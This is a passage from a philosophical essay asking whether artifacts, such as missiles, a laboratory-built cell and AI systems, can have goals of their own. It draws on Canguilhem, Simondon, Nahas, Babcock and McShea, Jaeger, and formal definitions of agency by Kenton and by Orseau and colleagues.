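This is a good argument that not every purpose can come from somebody else, but it does not show that a thing whose purposes came from somebody else can never have purposes of its own. Similarly, not all money can be borrowed, since somebody must have had it to lend, but a person who starts a business with a loan can still earn money of their own. The pilot under orders is also a counterexample to the stronger conclusion, because the pilot may want to get home alive even though the commander chose the destination.

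Jonas excludes the steering device mainly because it does not have to act in order to keep existing. A living thing does, and he thought that this gives it a stake in what happens. But this reason would not exclude something people built that had to keep itself going as an organism does. Jonas might have resisted this conclusion, since he also believed that we recognise purpose in other living things through our own inner experience. He would probably have wanted to know whether the built thing had an inner life, which is also a question about its present state rather than its origin.

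The philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued in a 1947 lecture that we should understand machines through organisms instead of the other way round. A pulley extends the human arm, so it is a kind of additional organ. Once machines had their own store of energy, it became easier to forget that they depended on people. Canguilhem thought that self-regulating machines still depended on people, who had put them in charge of other machines.

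Canguilhem also noted that organisms build, regulate and repair themselves, while machines need people to watch over them and fix them. A machine has a fixed purpose and cannot take over the work of another kind of machine, whereas an organ can have several functions and can sometimes stand in for another organ. He concluded that machines are more purposive than organisms. An organism has "less purpose and more potentialities" because it can improvise. He added that no machine can be ill. Organisms can be healthy or sick because their condition matters to them.

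The claim that a machine's purpose is fixed is less convincing now, since the same computer can calculate wages and play chess. Canguilhem could reply that the user chooses the program, so the computer hasn't improvised anything. His point about illness is harder to answer. When a clock stops, this is bad for its owner but not for the clock. This seems to be because nothing in the clock depends on its telling the right time. If people built something whose parts depended on one another's work, a fault in one part could be bad for the rest, and Canguilhem's argument would give us no reason to deny that the whole thing was ill.

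Gilbert Simondon, one of Canguilhem's students, came closer to arguing from construction alone. He said that a technical object begins as a set of scientific ideas that someone translates into matter, while an organism is a material thing from the start. He concluded that self-regulating machines are "still artificial", however alive they may seem.

Simondon explained what is special about organisms by what they do. A crystal in a strong enough solution grows at its surface and stops when it has used up the dissolved material. An organism also draws on its surroundings, but it keeps itself able to go on changing, and it reorganises itself from within to deal with new problems. This difference does not depend on how either of them began. A salt crystal in a chemist's beaker grows in the same way as one beside a salt lake. If organisms are special because of how they continue to develop, then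 something an engineer designed might in principle come to develop that way too.

### Does the designer decide what a thing is for?

Nahas argues more systematically that the purposes of artifacts are derivative. On his view, a thing has a function, as the soldier's helmet does, when an agent's goal explains its part in some activity. To say what its function is, we have to say "for whom it is a function, and to what purpose".

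A hammer or a knife has a function only because there are agents. An agent's ends do not depend on tools in the same way, since an agent can have an end without having found any means to it. Nahas therefore thinks we cannot explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with artifacts.

Nahas denies that designers have special authority over the things they make. Making a screwdriver and using it are different activities, and the screwdriver can have a different function in each. When someone opens a can of paint with it, it is for opening the can, whatever the manufacturer had in mind. We often ask what the designer intended because the designer is likely to know what the thing is good for. Without being told, it would be hard to guess that an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is good for printing tiny patterns on microchips. But designers also overlook some of the best uses of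 what they make.

If a designer's intentions do not determine what a screwdriver is for when someone else uses it, they can hardly determine whether a made thing has goals of its own. Nahas does not draw this inference, and the last page of his dissertation may seem to rule it out, since he writes there that an artifact's purpose never comes from "an intrinsic fact" about it.

This sentence could mean that a thing's function as a tool always depends on the agents who make or use it, or that nothing people make could ever be an agent. His arguments about hammers and screwdrivers support only the first reading. A horse's function as a plough animal also depends on the farmer, but the horse is still an agent.

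Nahas's account of agents seems to allow that something that started as an artifact could become an agent, though his conclusion does not discuss this. He holds that an agent pursues a way of life, in which its many activities fit together, and that this comes from dispositions within the agent. He prefers an account on which the essential properties of a species are intrinsic, while some other philosophers identify them with facts about the species' history and its relations to other things. He also draws on Christopher Austin's suggestion that other forms of life could have these dispositions with a different material basis. If an artifact had the right dispositions, its origin would not seem to prevent it from being an agent.

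This would still be a demanding test. A way of life includes growing, ageing and usually reproducing, along with whatever the organism does to feed and protect itself. A missile has one task, and nothing it does is part of a larger pattern of activity of its own. It fails the test because of what it is like now, so a missile assembled by chance by lightning would fail too.

### The case against two kinds of teleology

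Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that organisms and artifacts have the same kind of purpose, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They trace the distinction between the two to Aristotle's *Physics*, which says that animals and plants have a source of change within themselves, while a bed or a coat does not. A carpenter gives the bed its shape. Babcock and McShea agree with Aristotle about the bed, but they think that all goal-directed things, including animals and plants, get their direction from outside.

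In Babcock and McShea's field theory, an object's direction toward a goal comes from the fields around it. Sound from a ship, for example, spreads through the water and guides a homing torpedo. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the sound still reaches it and guides it back. The Earth's magnetic field similarly guides some sea turtles to the beach where they hatched. Although only the torpedo was designed, Babcock and McShea see no difference in how the two get their direction.

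They also use the example of young sunflowers, which turn during the day to follow the sun. The plants need internal machinery to do this, but the machinery doesn't determine which way they should face. In a greenhouse with a fixed light, the plants stop turning from east to west.

Shellfish were a problem for Aristotle, who believed that they form spontaneously when the right mixture of earth and water warms up. He thought that in sexual reproduction the father passes on a form that directs the offspring's development, but a shellfish that arose from mud would have no father and so no obvious inner source of direction. Babcock and McShea point out that their theory could explain such a case, since the surroundings could direct the process. Shellfish do not arise this way, so the example mainly shows that the ancient division was less secure than it looks.

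Human intentions are a harder case for Babcock and McShea, because an intention to buy bread seems to come from inside the shopper. They reply that the intention is external to the shopper's conscious thoughts. Those thoughts wander to the car keys or a telephone call, and the intention keeps bringing them back to bread, much as a field brings back a particle. The intention may have come from the smell of a bakery or a newspaper advertisement.

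This unifies many cases, but the meaning of "external" changes between them. Young sunflowers turn back towards the east at night, without sunlight to guide them, so an internal clock seems to provide some of the direction. Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, the fear of spiders that researchers have observed in six-month-old infants. They say the fear's external sources are the processes that shaped the infant's brain and the surroundings in which our ancestors evolved. These explain how the infant came to have the fear, but they do not guide the infant as sound guides a torpedo. When nothing outside a system seems to direct it now, Babcock and McShea appeal instead to how it was constructed.

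Still, their paper poses a serious problem for the argument that the missile's goals are not its own because they came from outside. Squirrels did not choose to want food, and people do not choose most of what they want. If outside influence were enough to make a goal derivative, every goal would be.

A defender of the division can reply that engineers have purposes and natural selection does not, so the missile's goal is copied from another agent's and the squirrel's is not. This difference is real, but the sheepdog's goal is also copied. Breeders wanted sheep to move in certain ways and produced an animal that wants this too. So a purpose that came from another agent can still belong to the thing that now has it, and we need some other reason to deny that the missile's purpose is its own.

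Babcock and McShea end by asking whether we are entitled to a sharp division between natural and artificial life, or between natural and artificial intelligence, but they do not claim to have shown that torpedoes are agents. Their theory makes the division harder to draw, partly because it requires less of a goal-directed system. It counts both a torpedo and a turtle as goal-directed and leaves open whether anything matters to either of them.

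### A cell made in a laboratory

A missile is a poor test of whether being built by people stops a thing from having its own goals, because people also set the missile's goal and maintain it. We need something that people built but that maintains itself.

Biologists have already made part of a living cell. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised a genome and put it into a bacterium of a different species. The new genome took control of the cell, which then divided. The rest of the first cell came from an ordinary bacterium, so it is unclear whether to say that the researchers made a cell or altered one. Nahas raises a similar question about a stick that someone uses for walking. Nobody designed the stick, but it is hard to say whether it becomes a designed object when its owner trims it or adds a grip.

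Suppose scientists go further and, to produce insulin, build an entire cell from molecules they have made separately. Its enzymes, membrane and transporters maintain one another, so it meets the autonomy theorists' closure condition. It also has a receptor and a flagellum, and it swims towards sugar when sugar is scarce.

#### Construction

If only things that nobody assembled can be agents, the cell is not an agent, because scientists assembled it. But it soon begins to replace its own molecules, and after a while it may contain hardly any that the scientists put there. It then divides, and nobody assembled the two new cells, which came from a cell as all bacteria do.

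Someone who thinks that being assembled excludes a cell from agency has to say when the exclusion ends. If it ends at the first division, two cells with the same organisation and behaviour differ in whether they are agents. If it never ends, the exclusion does not depend on assembly, because nobody assembled the later cells. The objection must then be that the scientists' design persists in those cells, which is an objection about goal-setting.

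#### Goal-setting

The scientists wanted insulin, so producing it is a purpose the cell has for them. Doing so uses the cell's energy and materials and does nothing to keep the cell going. If a mutation stops one cell from making insulin, that cell may grow faster than the others. The scientists will call this a failure, but the cell will be better at maintaining itself. So we can judge the cell by two standards, and only one comes from what the scientists wanted. If a missile turns away from its target, its makers will also call this a failure, but it is hard to find any other standard by which the missile has done well.

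It is less clear who set the cell's goal of reaching sugar. The scientists gave it a receptor so that it would find food, and we could say they designed this goal too. A critic could go further and say the cell's survival is only the scientists' project, which the cell carries out for them.

But suppose the scientists lose interest in insulin and pour the cells down a drain. Nobody now wants the cells to survive, but some still swim towards sugar and use it to rebuild their enzymes. The scientists' plans explain why the first cell had a receptor, but not what the sugar does for a cell in the drain or why the cell will fall apart without it. Similarly, when parents have a child because they want help on the farm, we don't infer that the child eats only on the parents' behalf.

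#### Maintenance

The cell rebuilds its own parts. Scientists supply it with sugar and warmth in the laboratory, but this doesn't disqualify it, just as being fed by a farmer doesn't disqualify a horse. If someone had to inject one of its essential enzymes, the cell would fail the closure condition, at least for that enzyme. A cell with natural ancestors and the same defect would fail equally, because the condition concerns how a cell is maintained, not where it came from.

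The autonomy theory therefore seems to imply that the cell is an agent. Fulda notes that the theory separates agents from flames, hurricanes and artifacts by their physical constitution. The laboratory cell is an artifact if "artifact" means something that people made, but its physical constitution groups it with other living cells. So autonomy theorists who say that artifacts have only extrinsic purposes must mean things like cars and knives, which do not maintain themselves.

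On the ecological account, the cell is an agent if it pursues its goals persistently and by varied means. Fulda says this account draws no strict line between agents and other systems, so a very simple cell might be a borderline case. The reason would be its simple behaviour, and an equally simple bacterium with natural ancestors would also be borderline.

On the argument from history, however, goals require selected functions, so the first cell has no goals, because it has no ancestors. A defender might reply that the scientists copied the cell's parts from evolved bacteria, and that the copies inherit the originals' functions. In that case, being built by people doesn't prevent the cell from having goals. If the scientists had invented every part themselves, the cell would have no goals on this argument, but only because its parts would have no history of selection. The same is true of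 the chance squirrel, which had no designer.

### AI systems

AI systems differ from the laboratory cell because people build them, train them towards certain results and maintain the computers they run on. Writers who ask whether such systems are agents differ widely in how much they rely on these facts.

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger denies that AI systems are agents. He argues that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an external agent gives an algorithm both its environment and its target. He also points out that an organism has no separate software, while engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as independent as possible.

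This argument combines a claim about who sets a system's goals with a claim about whether the system makes and maintains itself. As the sheepdog shows, a system can be an agent even if people supply its target. The claim about self-manufacture is stronger. A program does not build or repair the chips it runs on, so if the autonomy theorists are right, it lacks something an agent needs. This objection is based on the program's present organisation, so it applies to algorithms on ordinary computers but would not exclude the laboratory cell, which manufactures itself.

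*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The definition doesn't mention self-manufacture. The mouse at the junction counts as an agent because it would change its route to the cheese once it learned that we had rearranged the passages.

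To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An ordinary graph might have variables for the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets any cheese. They add a second set of variables for how each of these responds to its causes, including one for the mouse's policy and one for where the passages lead. We can then change where the passages lead and see whether the policy changes. Roughly, the mouse is an agent if its policy responds to such changes because they affect whether it gets the cheese.

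Under this definition, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the process that created it is included. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

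They say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. If the engineers changed what the actions led to and trained the system again, it would learn a different policy, so the training process and the system together count as an agent. The trained policy alone usually doesn't, because it stays the same after training. But a system that had learned to notice such changes and adjust to them while running would meet the definition without further training.

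Kenton and colleagues do not rule out that something is an agent just because somebody designed it. A fixed policy is not an agent under their account, because it would not adapt now, and this would be equally true if it had appeared by chance. The creation process matters only when we decide what to include in the system. If we include the process, we may find an agent that we would otherwise have missed.

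The definition also has an awkward consequence for bacteria. If we altered a bacterium so that its usual movements took it away from sugar, it might never correct them, although natural selection could eventually produce descendants that did. Like the thermostat, the bacterium would then not be an agent by itself, but it might be part of one that included its evolution.

A third approach uses behaviour alone. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing a system. We can describe it as a device, by giving a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by saying what it is trying to achieve and working out what it would do. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate which description is more probable, given what the system did:

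P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

Suppose we start by thinking the two descriptions equally likely, and then watch something move around a maze. If its path is four times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, the odds become four to one in favor of the agent description, so the probability that it is an agent is 80%. Someone who started with different odds would reach a different probability from the same path.

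Construction and maintenance affect this calculation only through the odds we start with, so nothing is excluded for having a designer or the wrong kind of parts. A missile could count as an agent if "it is trying to hit the aircraft" predicted its path better than any simple rule did. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the missile lacks. If we say that it lacks a goal that nobody gave it, we also exclude the sheepdog's herding. If we say that nothing it does helps to keep it in existence, we exclude the missile for a reason that would not apply to every made thing.
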